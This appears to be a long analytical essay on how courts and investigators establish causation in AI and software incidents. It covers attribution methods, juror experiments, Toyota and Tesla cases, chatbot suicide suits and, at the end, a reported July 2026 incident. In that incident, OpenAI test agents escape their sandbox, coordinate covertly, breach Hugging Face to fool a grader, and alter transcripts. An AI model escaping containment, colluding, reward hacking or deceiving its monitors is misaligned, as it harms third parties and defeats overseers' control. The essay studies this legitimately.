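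These guarantees depend on three assumptions: investigators can rerun the system exactly, agents influence one another only through recorded messages, and nobody steals a signing key. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the agents' coordination off the record, about 16% of the responsibility became invisible, but Audita still blamed nobody wrongly.

Audita was tested on failures by a team of language models solving school mathematics problems, and on CulpaBench, a set of simulated robot accidents based on 42 public accident records. The error in the table is the distance between a method's responsibility scores and the correct ones, so an error of zero means the scores are exactly right.

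| Method | Mathematics failures | Two sufficient commands | Average over five accident patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge reading the whole log | 0.589 | 0.500 | 0.303 |
| Removing one step at a time | 0.408 | 1.000 | 0.433 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 | 0.833 | 0.452 |
| Audita | 0.170 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Methods that name one culprit are bound to do badly when either of two commands would have been enough to cause the accident. A written log may also not be enough to identify the causes. In one accident pattern, a lock stopped the second command before it reached the robot, but the log is the same as when both commands got through. Someone who reads only the messages has to give the same answer in both cases, and will be wrong in one of them.

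Du and Chen calculated the correct answers for CulpaBench by exact replay, using much the same definition of responsibility that Audita applies. Audita's perfect scores therefore show that it applies the definition correctly, but not that a court or an engineer should accept it. On the mathematics failures, a version of Audita without the duties had an error of 0.408, the same as removing one step at a time. So Audita's improvement on these failures came from knowing who was supposed to do what, and its more elaborate definition of a cause made no measurable difference.

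Du and Chen report that changing only the list of duties reversed the finding of culpability in about 70% of the incidents they tested. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) sensibly limits such lists by saying that a checking agent should not bear responsibility for an error merely because it could have caught it, if nobody had assigned it that check. The provider and the advisory firm would probably write the list, and each would have a reason to give the other more duties.

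Real incidents would be harder in other ways. The tests involved no physical robots or commercial systems, and Audita does no better than an AI judge on the Who&When logs, which nobody can replay. Each extra candidate cause roughly doubles the computing time, from about one second for eight candidates to a minute for 14. Audita also cannot handle harm that builds up gradually instead of happening at one moment. It might therefore help with the assistant's unauthorized payment but not with the weeks of bad advice. A poisoned training example would also fall outside its scope because it is not a message between agents.

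### How people divide the blame

Jurors will not calculate degrees of responsibility, and experiments suggest that their judgments depend on factors these measures leave out. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI*, Carro and Lagnado gave people in Britain and the United States a story about stolen money. In one version, a user tells an AI system to hack a bank, and it does. In another, the AI system tells the user to do the hacking, and he does. Participants rated both the user and the AI system from 0 to 100.

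| The one who did the hacking | AI system | Human | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much it or he caused the loss | 62 | 84 | 0.88 |
| How much it or he was to blame | 47 | 87 | 1.51 |
| How likely the loss was without it or him | 22 | 29 | 0.27 (not significant) |

An effect size of 1.51 means the average ratings were about one and a half standard deviations apart, a very large difference for the same act. The gap narrowed when the order was only to make money and the hacker chose the method. Blame was then 94 for the human and 74 for the AI system (*d* = 0.94).

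One weakness of this comparison is that the two versions came from separate experiments, with about 54 people in the first and 78 in the second, who were on average seven years older. Other work also finds that it matters whether a human or an AI system acted. In *Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents*, Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado asked 298 people about a therapist whose patient came to harm. When the therapist showed little or moderate empathy, participants held a human therapist more responsible than the supervisor, but made no such distinction between an AI therapist and its supervisor.

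The number of causes in the story also affects the causal ratings. When the AI system chose to hack the bank on its own, participants gave the user an average causal rating of 51. In a version that split the system into a language model and a tool that carried out its plans, the user's rating fell to 25, though he had done the same thing. Adding a careless developer instead lowered it from 51 to 38. Participants rated each party separately, so one party's rating did not have to fall when another was added.

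Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, studied how people divide fault into percentages. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four AI cases, and 36% gave some fault to the AI system in at least one. The researchers then explained that the system could not legally be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the victim, the user and the company that had deployed it.

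When participants reassigned blame without the AI system, 73% of the answers that had blamed it moved some of its share to the victim or the user instead of giving it all to the company. This figure overstates the problem, because scaling up everyone's remaining share in proportion would have the same effect. But in 27% of the answers, the victim or the user gained more than scaling up would explain. One participant first assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system, then changed this to 25% for the victim, 30% for the company and 45% for the user. Under a rule that reduces compensation by the victim's own share of fault, a victim who lost $100,000 would receive $75,000 instead of the $90,000 due if the company had taken on the system's share.

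Jurors who compared explanations would have these habits too. A provider could improve its chances by drawing attention to a careless employee at the advisory firm, or by describing its own product as several components. An absolute threshold wouldn't remove the problem, because jurors would still be judging the same story, but it wouldn't make the result depend on which causes were presented together. A partial remedy might be for the judge to ask what would have happened without each cause before asking who was responsible. This might produce more consistent answers, because the but-for ratings differed much less between the human and the AI system than the ratings of cause and blame did.

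One of Nguyen and colleagues' results supports a comparative standard. They asked participants whether each party had caused the harm, had a duty to prevent it and could have prevented it. When these answers counted more heavily against one party than another, participants assigned that party at least as much fault 84% of the time, compared with 58% if the shares had been assigned at random. But they gave two parties with identical answers shares within ten points of each other only 37% of the time, compared with 27% at random. People seem to be better at ranking parties by fault than at judging how much their fault differs, and relative plausibility mainly requires a ranking.

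### Combined explanations

Supporters of relative plausibility can give a good reply to the problem of joint causes, that one of the explanations can combine them. Pardo and Allen have the fact-finder choose an account of the whole event, and that account can include two causes. In the earlier comparison, poisoned data and the corrupted entry each left something unexplained, but together they explain everything. The combined account requires two separate acts, or one fraudster who did both, so the fact-finder has to decide whether explaining more is worth the loss of simplicity.

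Combined accounts also make the list much longer. The four causes and the weak check can combine in 31 ways, and ten causes can combine in 1,023. Most combinations will be far-fetched, but somebody has to decide which to leave out. A longer list also leaves less probability, on average, for each account.

Suppose the evidence supports these figures for the bad advice.

| Explanation | Probability |
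|---|---|
| Poisoned data alone | 0.35 |
| Corrupted entry alone | 0.15 |
| Both, either of which would have been enough | 0.20 |
| Injected instruction | 0.18 |
| Model update | 0.12 |

Poisoned data alone is the best explanation, so the client wins on a simple comparison. If the list left out the combined account, however, jurors would have to reassign its 0.20 to the other explanations. If they gave it all to the corrupted entry, perhaps because they had seen the document but not a poisoned example, the two explanations would tie at 0.35 and the client would lose.

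The definition of a cause matters just as much under an absolute threshold of 50%, because it determines what the client has to prove. The poisoned data was a but-for cause only if it acted alone, which has a probability of 0.35, so the client loses. Under the NESS test, it was also a cause if it acted together with the other cause, which raises the probability to 0.55, so the client wins.

### Finding out how often causes combine

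For a single incident, investigators can often settle the question by replaying the incident with every combination of the suspected causes. Two causes require four sets of replays and five require 32, which is 6,400 runs at 200 runs per set. This is feasible with a text assistant if the provider has kept the model, but a court that has only the logs cannot do it.

Joint causes are a serious objection to comparison in general only if they are common. Du and Chen found that 95% to 98% of the failures in their mathematics tests had more than one cause, but mainly because they counted the agent that should have caught the mistake as well as the one that made it. Counting this way would give almost any accident more than one cause. A register of real incidents that investigators had replayed with different combinations of causes removed would give a better figure. If removing one particular cause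 usually stopped the harm, and removing any other made no difference, ranking single causes would seldom mislead anyone.

If joint causes proved common, the next step would be to test the jury's instructions. Researchers could plant known pairs of causes in a few dozen AI assistants and show the evidence to three groups of mock jurors. One group would choose from a list of single causes, another from a list that included the combinations, and the third would answer a separate question about each cause. Supporters of relative plausibility should expect the second group to identify the planted causes at least as often as the third. If the second group did worse, offering a combined account would be a sound reply in theory, but jurors could not use it.

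## How courts have handled disputed software and AI causes

American courts were choosing between possible causes long before anyone sued over software. In a lawsuit over an illness, a doctor testifying as an expert often lists the possible causes, then rules out those that don't fit the patient. Lawyers call this differential etiology. In *Westberry v. Gislaved Gummi* (1999), a factory worker blamed his sinus disease on the talc that coated the rubber parts he handled. His symptoms eased when he stayed away from work and came back when he returned, which is roughly like replaying an incident with and without the suspected cause. A federal appeals court accepted his doctor's opinion partly because of this pattern.

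### Ruling out causes when many are unknown

In federal courts, a judge must accept an expert's method before the jury hears the expert's conclusion. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the testimony must help the jury, rest on enough facts and come from reliable methods that the expert has applied reliably. Since December 2023, the rule has expressly required the side calling the expert to show that the testimony more likely than not meets these requirements. An expert who uses differential etiology therefore needs evidence that each cause on the list can produce the illness, and a good reason for each one ruled out. Schachtman Law, however, cites decisions from several states that let a defendant's expert suggest other causes that are merely possible, because the defendant does not have the burden of proof.

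Ruling out other causes fails as a method when many cases have no known cause. In *Milward v. Rust-Oleum* (2016), a man blamed his rare leukaemia on benzene in paint products. His expert ruled out smoking and obesity, but 70% to 80% of cases of this leukaemia have no known cause, and she had no reliable way to show that his was not one of them. The appeals court agreed that the jury should not hear her opinion.

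Suppose a disease has three known causes, each responsible for 10% of cases, and the other 70% are unexplained. If an expert rules out two of the known causes, the third is the only known cause left, but its probability is 10/80, or 12.5%. If each known cause had accounted for 30% of cases, the probability would be 30/40, or 75%.

A patient with an unusually heavy exposure can sometimes avoid the problem by relying on studies of similar people. If the exposure triples the risk, on the usual assumptions two of every three cases among those people would not have happened without it. In general, the proportion is (*R* − 1)/*R*, where *R* is the factor by which the exposure multiplies the risk, so it exceeds 50% when the risk more than doubles.

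Nobody has comparable studies for AI incidents. If there is a 20% chance that an unknown cause produced the assistant's bad advice, an investigator who rules out every listed cause except poisoned data can raise the probability of poisoned data from 32% to 62% (0.32/0.52). If the chance of an unknown cause is 50%, ruling out the same causes raises it only to 29%. Differential etiology looks like choosing the best explanation, and "something unknown" is rarely an attractive one. But judges who reject differential etiology in cases like *Milward* apply something closer to an absolute threshold.

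### NASA's search for a fault in Toyota's software

The best-documented software dispute began when drivers reported that their Toyotas had accelerated on their own. Toyota blamed floor mats that trapped the pedal, sticking accelerators and the drivers themselves, according to the NZ Herald. Many drivers blamed the electronic throttle, in which a computer uses the pedal's position to control how much air enters the engine.

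The federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, asked NASA engineers to examine Toyota's electronic throttle control system. Their 2011 study was part of a wider review that, according to the National Academies, also covered complaints, warranty data and crash investigations. As quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System*, the engineers found no proof that the electronics caused the large throttle openings drivers reported and did not consider them a likely cause, but added that the lack of proof "does not mean it could not occur". In another passage, quoted by The Legal Examiner, they wrote that the system was too complex for anyone to prove it safe, and that the absence of proof "does not vindicate the system".

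Safety investigators favour graded findings like this one, which distinguished what the engineers thought unlikely from what they could not establish. The U.S. Department of Transportation was blunter in its official announcement, saying that the two agencies had identified no electronic cause of dangerous acceleration and no new mechanical cause beyond sticking and trapped pedals.

Neither version could settle a lawsuit over a particular crash. Even if pedals and drivers explained 99% of the reports, a claimant might have evidence that her crash was among the other 1%.

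### *Bookout v. Toyota*

In September 2007 a 2005 Toyota Camry crashed into a wall in Eufaula, Oklahoma, injuring the driver, Jean Bookout, and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Before the 2013 trial, a Toyota spokeswoman said that the company's electronics could not cause unintended acceleration in any real-world scenario (Claims Journal, 2013).

The claimants' software expert, Michael Barr, had led a team that read Toyota's source code over about 18 months. They worked in a secure room where guards stopped anyone from bringing paper in or out, according to Safety Research & Strategies (2013). *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, the slides Barr prepared for the trial, describes how the software could open the throttle. The software ran 24 programs, called tasks. One task, which the court documents call Task X, calculated how far the throttle should open and also ran most of the protections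 against a fault. A single memory error could stop Task X and those protections with it. The throttle could then stick where it was, or open further if the error also changed the stored throttle command.

The claimants' team tested this by deliberately stopping tasks in similar cars. In one test, a Camry set to cruise at 68 mph went past 90 mph, and no protection acted for 30 seconds. If the driver was touching the brake when Task X stopped, a backup acted only after the driver took their foot completely off the brake, which few frightened drivers would do.

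The tests showed that the failure could happen, but not that it had happened to Bookout. No one could test every possibility, because 24 tasks, each either running or stopped, give 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, combinations. Barr also argued that NASA had worked with incomplete information. He said NASA had wrongly believed that the main computer's memory was protected against random errors, and had not received the code for a second chip that monitored the first.

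Barr could not say for certain which defect was responsible, because the software did not record its own failures. He therefore compared the explanations.

| Explanation | Evidence in Barr's slides |
|---|---|
| Bookout pressed the wrong pedal | Schwarz had described an alert driver using the brakes |
| A floor mat trapped the accelerator | Photographs gave no sign of it |
| A mechanical part failed | Inspections found no fault |
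| The electronic system opened the throttle | The car travelled further than it should have with the throttle closed |

The distance mainly supports a software fault if Bookout was braking, because the throttle would also have been open if a mat had trapped the pedal or she had pressed the wrong pedal. Schwarz's account therefore mattered a great deal.

Barr used the language of both rival standards on a single slide. He called misbehaviour by the throttle system "more likely than other causes", which is a comparison, and thought it "more likely than not" that Task X had stopped unnoticed, which is an absolute claim. It is unclear whether the first phrase means more likely than each other cause separately or than all of them together.

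The jury found for the claimants in October 2013. Los Angeles Times' *Jury hits Toyota with $3-million verdict in sudden acceleration death case* (2013) put the total compensation at $3 million. According to the District Court of Oklahoma County's *Verdict Form*, the jury upheld Bookout's product liability claim but rejected her claim that Toyota had deceived her. It also found, by clear and convincing evidence, that Toyota had acted in reckless disregard of her rights. Toyota settled before the jury could decide on punitive damages.

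Barr (2013) wrote in *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* that the jury decided defects in the engine software directly caused the crash. The jurors probably did reason that way, but on the verdict form they only had to choose which side should win each claim. They did not have to name a defect or agree that Task X had stopped. The form also does not show whether they asked if a software fault was more than 50% probable or simply thought it the better explanation.

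Earlier that month, a California jury had cleared Toyota over a fatal crash in a 2006 Camry. Comparing the two verdicts reveals little about the standard of proof because, according to Barr, the *Bookout* jurors were the first to hear any expert opinion about defects in Toyota's software.

### Inferring a fault that nobody has reproduced

A federal judge in California, James Selna, faced the same problem that month in a case from Georgia. In April 2009 Ida Starr St. John had stopped her 2005 Camry at a stop sign outside a school. She testified that when she took her foot off the brake, the car "just went wild" and the brakes would not stop it. The car crossed the school grounds, struck a tree and hit a brick column at the gymnasium entrance. Toyota argued that she had pressed the accelerator by mistake.

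*In re Toyota Motor Corp. Unintended Acceleration Marketing, Sales Practices* (Selna, 2013) limited what the plaintiff's experts could say. One expert had identified a programming error that he thought could open the throttle fully. Judge Selna excluded this theory because the expert could have tested it and hadn't. He had already struck out a report on the error that, according to OC Weekly, was filed four months late. He also stopped Barr from blaming Task X, because if that task had stopped, it would have frozen the throttle at its last setting, and the car had been standing still. The experts could explain how memory errors arise and why the protections might fail, but they could not testify that a software defect had caused the crash, because in his view they had shown only a "mere possibility" that it had.

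Selna nevertheless refused to dismiss the claim that the car's design was defective. Georgia law does not require a claimant to identify the precise defect, and he thought a jury could infer one from St. John's testimony and the experts' account of the software. He acknowledged that no published Georgia decision had applied this reasoning to a design defect. A federal court in Georgia had dismissed a similar claim about a Ford that caught fire, because the owners' expert would not say that a faulty switch had probably caused the fire. Selna did not consider himself bound by that decision and thought Georgia's own courts would disagree with it.

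His reasoning depended heavily on the missing records. He wrote that if the Camry had tracked its own failures, the absence of a recorded failure would have supported Toyota, but because it hadn't, the absence was inconclusive. A likelihood ratio leads to the same conclusion. If the two explanations are equally probable at first, and a system that logs 90% of its failures has an empty log, the probability of a software fault falls from 50% to 9% (0.1/1.1). If the system never logs failures, the log would be empty under either explanation, so the probability stays at 50%.

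Selna also relied on an example in the *Restatement*, in which a new car's steering fails and an expert can name four possible defects but can't say that any one of them was probably responsible. The jury may still infer that a defect caused the crash. This inference groups the possible defects together, just as the defrauded client would add the probabilities of poisoned data and a bad update, and it is compatible with an absolute threshold. It also resembles the malfunction doctrine. Such presumptions still matter in large cases. *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On* (Rabb, 2026) reports that a Florida appeals court upheld a $103 million award against Ford over a modified Mustang that exploded.

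The weakest part of the ruling is its treatment of driver error. Selna reasoned that if the jurors believed St. John had not pressed the accelerator, that would establish a malfunction. The logic is right, but it makes the case depend on testimony that proves little even if sincere, because a driver who presses the wrong pedal usually thinks it is the brake and would testify in much the same way. Physical evidence can be just as ambiguous. The car's recorder showed a speed of 44 to 48 mph at impact, while a claimants' expert calculated that the car could have reached 51. He suggested that it was slower because either the throttle had not been fully open or the brakes had been working against the engine. The first explanation would fit a half-pressed accelerator, and the second would support St. John's account.

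The court ruled only that a jury could hear the case. It made no finding about what had happened. That December, Toyota began settlement talks over the remaining federal injury claims.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a software fault and a driver's mistake were compatible explanations of the crash, whereas in the Toyota cases they were rivals. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot on. Autopilot can steer and control the car's speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. McGee bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a stop sign and a red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

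Tesla said that McGee alone was responsible, because he had taken his eyes off the road and was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the system's control of speed. The claimants agreed that he had been careless but argued that Tesla had also contributed by letting drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, checking their attention poorly and exaggerating what the system could do. The crash might have needed both an inattentive driver and a system that let him stop paying attention, in which case each was a but-for cause.

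The two sides also fought over the crash data. The car had sent a recording to Tesla's servers within minutes of the collision and then deleted its own copy. Tesla told the claimants that it did not have the recording, but found it after their expert recovered traces of the upload from the car's computer. The claimants accused Tesla of hiding the file, while Tesla said it had made an honest mistake. The claimants used the data to argue that the car had detected the obstacle ahead and failed to warn McGee. If their expert had found nothing, the jury would have had to compare the explanations without some of the best evidence, and a lower standard of proof would not have produced it.

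In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. The 33% is Tesla's share of the responsibility, which the jury divided among parties whose conduct it had already found to be a cause. If the jurors had thought there was only a one-in-three chance that Tesla had contributed, they should have found for Tesla.

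The verdict isn't yet final. Tesla has appealed, and on 9 July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting it, according to 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese news report. They asked the appeals court to overturn the judgment, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. With Tesla owing $43 million in compensation, that would limit punitive damages to about $129 million and reduce the total from $243 million to about $172 million. Their main arguments are that excessive punishment discourages useful innovation and that the trial court ignored a limit in Florida law. These arguments concern the size of the award more than the cause of the crash.

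### When the harm passes through a person's decision

Lawsuits over chatbots and suicide raise a further difficulty, because the immediate cause of death was the person's own act. A claimant has to establish that the chatbot's conduct was a but-for cause of the death and that the law should hold the company responsible despite the person's own decision. American courts have traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause, meaning a later event that ends an earlier party's responsibility. They make exceptions, for example when the defendant's wrongdoing produced a mental state in which the person could not resist the impulse, or when a hospital or jail had a duty to keep the person safe. Some courts use the simpler test of whether the defendant could have foreseen the death.

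*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first of these cases to draw wide attention. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversation with a character on Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to invented personalities. Garcia alleged that the company had designed the app to make children emotionally dependent and had left out protections for them. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words as speech, and that the app was not a product under product liability law.

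In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, read the decision as a sign that courts may apply ordinary negligence and product liability law to such harms, at least in the early stages. That reading seems fair, but a judge considering whether to dismiss a claim assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true, so the decision did not establish why Setzer died. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families, which left causation untested.

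In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death. They also alleged that OpenAI's systems had flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm, which bears on whether the company could have foreseen the danger. OpenAI denied causing the death. It said that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT, that the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had broken its terms of use. Both sides' claims remain allegations until a court tests them.

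Ranking the two accounts would be a poor way to decide such a case, because a teenager's earlier despair and a chatbot's replies may both have contributed to his death. The replies may have mattered because he was already in despair. His history is relevant to a separate question, whether he would have died anyway. If a chatbot's replies raised the risk of suicide by half among users in the same condition, the formula for harmful exposures would attribute only one in three of those users' suicides to the replies (0.5/1.5), and that figure alone could not satisfy the civil standard. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much such replies raise the risk.

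Evidence from the conversations could be more persuasive than an average. Raine's parents allege that he wanted to leave something in view that would have alerted his family, and that ChatGPT advised him not to. If a court accepted that, it would have evidence about how this particular death might have been prevented. Experts could replay the conversations with the original model to test how often it gave such advice and whether a different design would have stopped it, but they could not test what Raine would have done next.

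State governments can avoid much of the difficulty of proving causation. Under consumer protection law, a state can generally win by proving that a company misled the public about a product's safety, without proving that the product caused any particular death. Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026, and by October several states were suing OpenAI. Those complaints are only allegations, and a win under consumer protection law would provide little evidence about whether a chatbot had killed anyone.

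### What the comparisons decided

Comparing explanations worked best in these disputes when the question was broad. A jury could decide between a driver's mistake and a fault in the car without knowing which line of code had failed, though an engineer would have learned almost nothing from the *Bookout* verdict about what to repair. The comparison also depended on evidence against the main rival explanation. Schwarz's account gave the jurors a reason to doubt that Bookout had pressed the wrong pedal, whereas the judge in *The Popi M* supported one theory only with his doubts about the other.

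The verdicts cannot show that comparing explanations leads to the right answer, because nobody knows what caused the crash in *Bookout*. They are also not a fair sample. Barr wrote in 2013 that about 500 injury claims against Toyota were still pending and that Toyota had settled some earlier ones. Companies have good reason to settle claims they expect to lose, so the cases that reach a jury may differ from the rest in ways that nobody can measure.

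Courts could find out how jurors reach their answers. Selna suggested that the *St. John* jury should state whether the driver had pressed the accelerator. A judge in an AI case could go further and ask jurors both whether a defect was more likely than not and whether it was more likely than the defendant's explanation. If many juries answered no to the first question and yes to the second, the choice of standard would be changing verdicts.

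## The investigation of OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI, Hugging Face and a small team of outside researchers each published an account of the incident. The agents left a detailed record, including their written reasoning, whereas Toyota's software did not record its own failures. Comparing explanations should therefore settle the cause here if it can do so for any AI incident.

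### What happened

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can attack software. Each agent gets a program with a known security flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another. About 95% of the agents that later joined the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

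On 8 July, agents that were stuck on their tasks began leaving messages for one another in an internal service that supplied software packages. Agents also used this service to reach the internet. On 10 July, one of them found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online. Over the next three days, agents used these credentials and previously unknown flaws to take over parts of Hugging Face's systems. About 1,200 agents used the service for messaging, and about 700 took part in the attack.

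Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion on 20 July, after one of its own security alerts, and disclosed the link the next day.

### The three accounts

Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) while it was still working out whether the intruder had reached customer data, and published a much longer reconstruction in late July. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report and a shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The outside researchers published on the same day. They were two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a contractor from the safety organisation Redwood Research.

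| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest | Ran the models and may be liable | Took no payment, but needs AI companies' cooperation | Victim, with security flaws of its own |
| Access | Models, training records, logs and staff | Six days at OpenAI, using data that OpenAI supplied | Its own systems, and logs from a sandbox the agents had used |
| Period | April to late July | Mainly 7 to 13 July | 9 to 13 July |
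| Main evidence | Reviews of millions of training and test runs | About 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files | About 17,600 recovered actions |
| Stated confidence | Firm on the events, hedged on the effects of training | "Preliminary answers" | Limited to the actions it could recover |

Hugging Face could reconstruct what the intruder did much better than why it did it. Its reconstruction, quoted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, describes a single autonomous agent, whereas the outside researchers counted hundreds. In *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, Willison (2026) praised the reconstruction's detail but noted that OpenAI had yet to explain how its agent had escaped. Hugging Face also relied on AI for the analysis. According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), it turned to GLM, a Chinese model,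 because the leading models' safety filters blocked the work.

The three accounts are less independent than they look. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's reconstruction, and OpenAI's own report draws on the outside inquiry. Where the accounts agree, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than three separate confirmations would be.

### How far the outside inquiry can be trusted

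In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the outside researchers Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain that OpenAI set the dates and could redact anything not already public. The seven questions they agreed with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked or whether OpenAI responded properly. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting decisions, though they stand by their findings.

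Most of the transcripts were too long for anyone to read in six days, so the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, do most of the analysis. The model overlooked data, invented differences between two sets of transcripts and tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. The researchers noticed no deliberate deception but cannot rule it out. They could not test the main research model because OpenAI had cut off access to it.

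The agents also tampered with some of the evidence. They expected an automated grader to read their transcripts, so they developed ways to make the transcripts show false results. Wijk and colleagues found this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of them, and every case they found was a small, obvious trial. But OpenAI's technical report states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. The two reports may describe different logs. Somebody should establish whether they do, since most of the conclusions about the agents' motives rest on these records.

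### The causes on offer

The reports propose six main causes between them.

| Proposed cause | Main evidence | Tested or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Training rewarded unintended shortcuts | Such shortcuts became more common during training, and some earned rewards | Inferred |
| Hard tasks with no safe way to stop | Agents on the message board mostly discussed tasks that no model had solved | Partly tested, by giving agents different budgets |
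| Communication between agents | Agents shared discoveries and gave one another work | Inferred from messages and transcripts |
| Weak isolation | Logs show how the agents reached the internet | Established from the logs |
| Missing monitoring and safeguards | Current monitors flag the agents' behaviour in the old records | Tested afterwards |
| Slow response to earlier warnings | Staff saw signs of trouble in May, June and early July | Inferred from the sequence of events |

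The first cause is reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way the designers didn't intend. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many approaches, and training makes the rewarded ones more frequent. If the grader looks only at the final answer, a model can be rewarded for stealing it. OpenAI found an example in its training records. An agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it broke into the place that held the original, copied it and received a high reward.

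In its shorter post, OpenAI calls the agents' attempts to cheat "a primary driver" of the incident, but this doesn't explain why they tried to cheat. OpenAI is more cautious about the reason, saying that the rewards "may have contributed" to the research model's tendency to probe systems it should have left alone. Such probing increased during a training run, which could be because of the rewards or because the model was getting better at finding weaknesses. OpenAI reports no comparison with a model trained without the rewarded shortcuts.

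The evidence about hard tasks is better. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 were 22% of all the tasks but 93% of the ones the agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to use the board. Because OpenAI set the limits on reasoning, this finding is closer to an experiment than most of the evidence. Neither report describes the obvious next step of giving agents an easy way to declare a task broken and seeing whether they stop.

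OpenAI tested the missing safeguards. It found that its current monitors, which read a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In another test, attempts to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases when the model ran with the instructions and software that accompany OpenAI's public products. These results are encouraging but preliminary. OpenAI had used the incident to improve the monitors for its review, so testing them on the same incident may overstate how well they work. It also does not name the model in the second test, and it had stopped running the main research model by 25 July.

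OpenAI had several documented warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June an alert led security staff to an ExploitGym run that was doing the same, and they advised that nobody needed to stop it. On 4 July agents used the package service so heavily that it went down. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the messages, and resumed the tests on 7 July. The technical report says that some early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, while the shorter post, published the same day, says they "should" have.

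### Which explanations compete

The six causes hardly compete. An agent with a habit of taking shortcuts would still have needed a way out of its isolated environment, and a way out would have done no harm if the agents had stayed on their tasks. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* similarly finds explanations based on the model alone weak, because so much surrounds the model. Asking whether reward hacking or weak isolation is the more plausible cause would be like ranking the advisory assistant's poisoned data against its weak payment check.

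There are two real disputes, however, and comparison helps with both. One is over why the agents attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, they were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could work out the flag for any task within hours of finding one another. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that a grader would also check how they had obtained the flag. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked so that they could fool it.

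The second explanation accounts for more of the evidence. It explains why the agents kept working for days after they had the answers, and why they were interested in altering transcripts. OpenAI's shorter post accepts much of it. The figures also support it, though less firmly. Among 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, GPT-5.6 Sol classified 97 as interested in the grader and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records, so at least 86 were interested in both. The grader was the main motive for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. The grader is therefore ahead of the alternative and above 50%, but the researchers had no time to check the classifications carefully, and 11 mistakes in its favour would put it below half. The agents' stated reasons may also be incomplete.

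The agents were wrong about the grader. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so they could have submitted their answers and received full marks without attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI's post describes this mistake but does not include it among the four patterns of misbehaviour it lists. The mistake may still have been a but-for cause of the attack. A sentence in the instructions explaining how the grader worked might have prevented the attack, although it would also have given the agents an easy way to cheat on the test.

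The other dispute is whether the incident was a fluke. OpenAI's technical report attributes it to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", meaning impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that led other models astray. The alternative is that the agents already tended to behave this way and OpenAI had not contained it. OpenAI's own timeline makes this more plausible. Agents built their first message board in May, while looking for a missing file on an unrelated task. That month, agents also used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials, although OpenAI has found no evidence linking this to the July attack. OpenAI erased the board in July, and new agents had another running about a day after the tests resumed, which would be surprising if the first had been a fluke. The scale of the July attack may have been exceptional, but the behaviour that led to it had been recurring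 for two months.

### Whether any cause passes 50%

Because the six causes are compatible, several could each be more than 50% likely to be a but-for cause.

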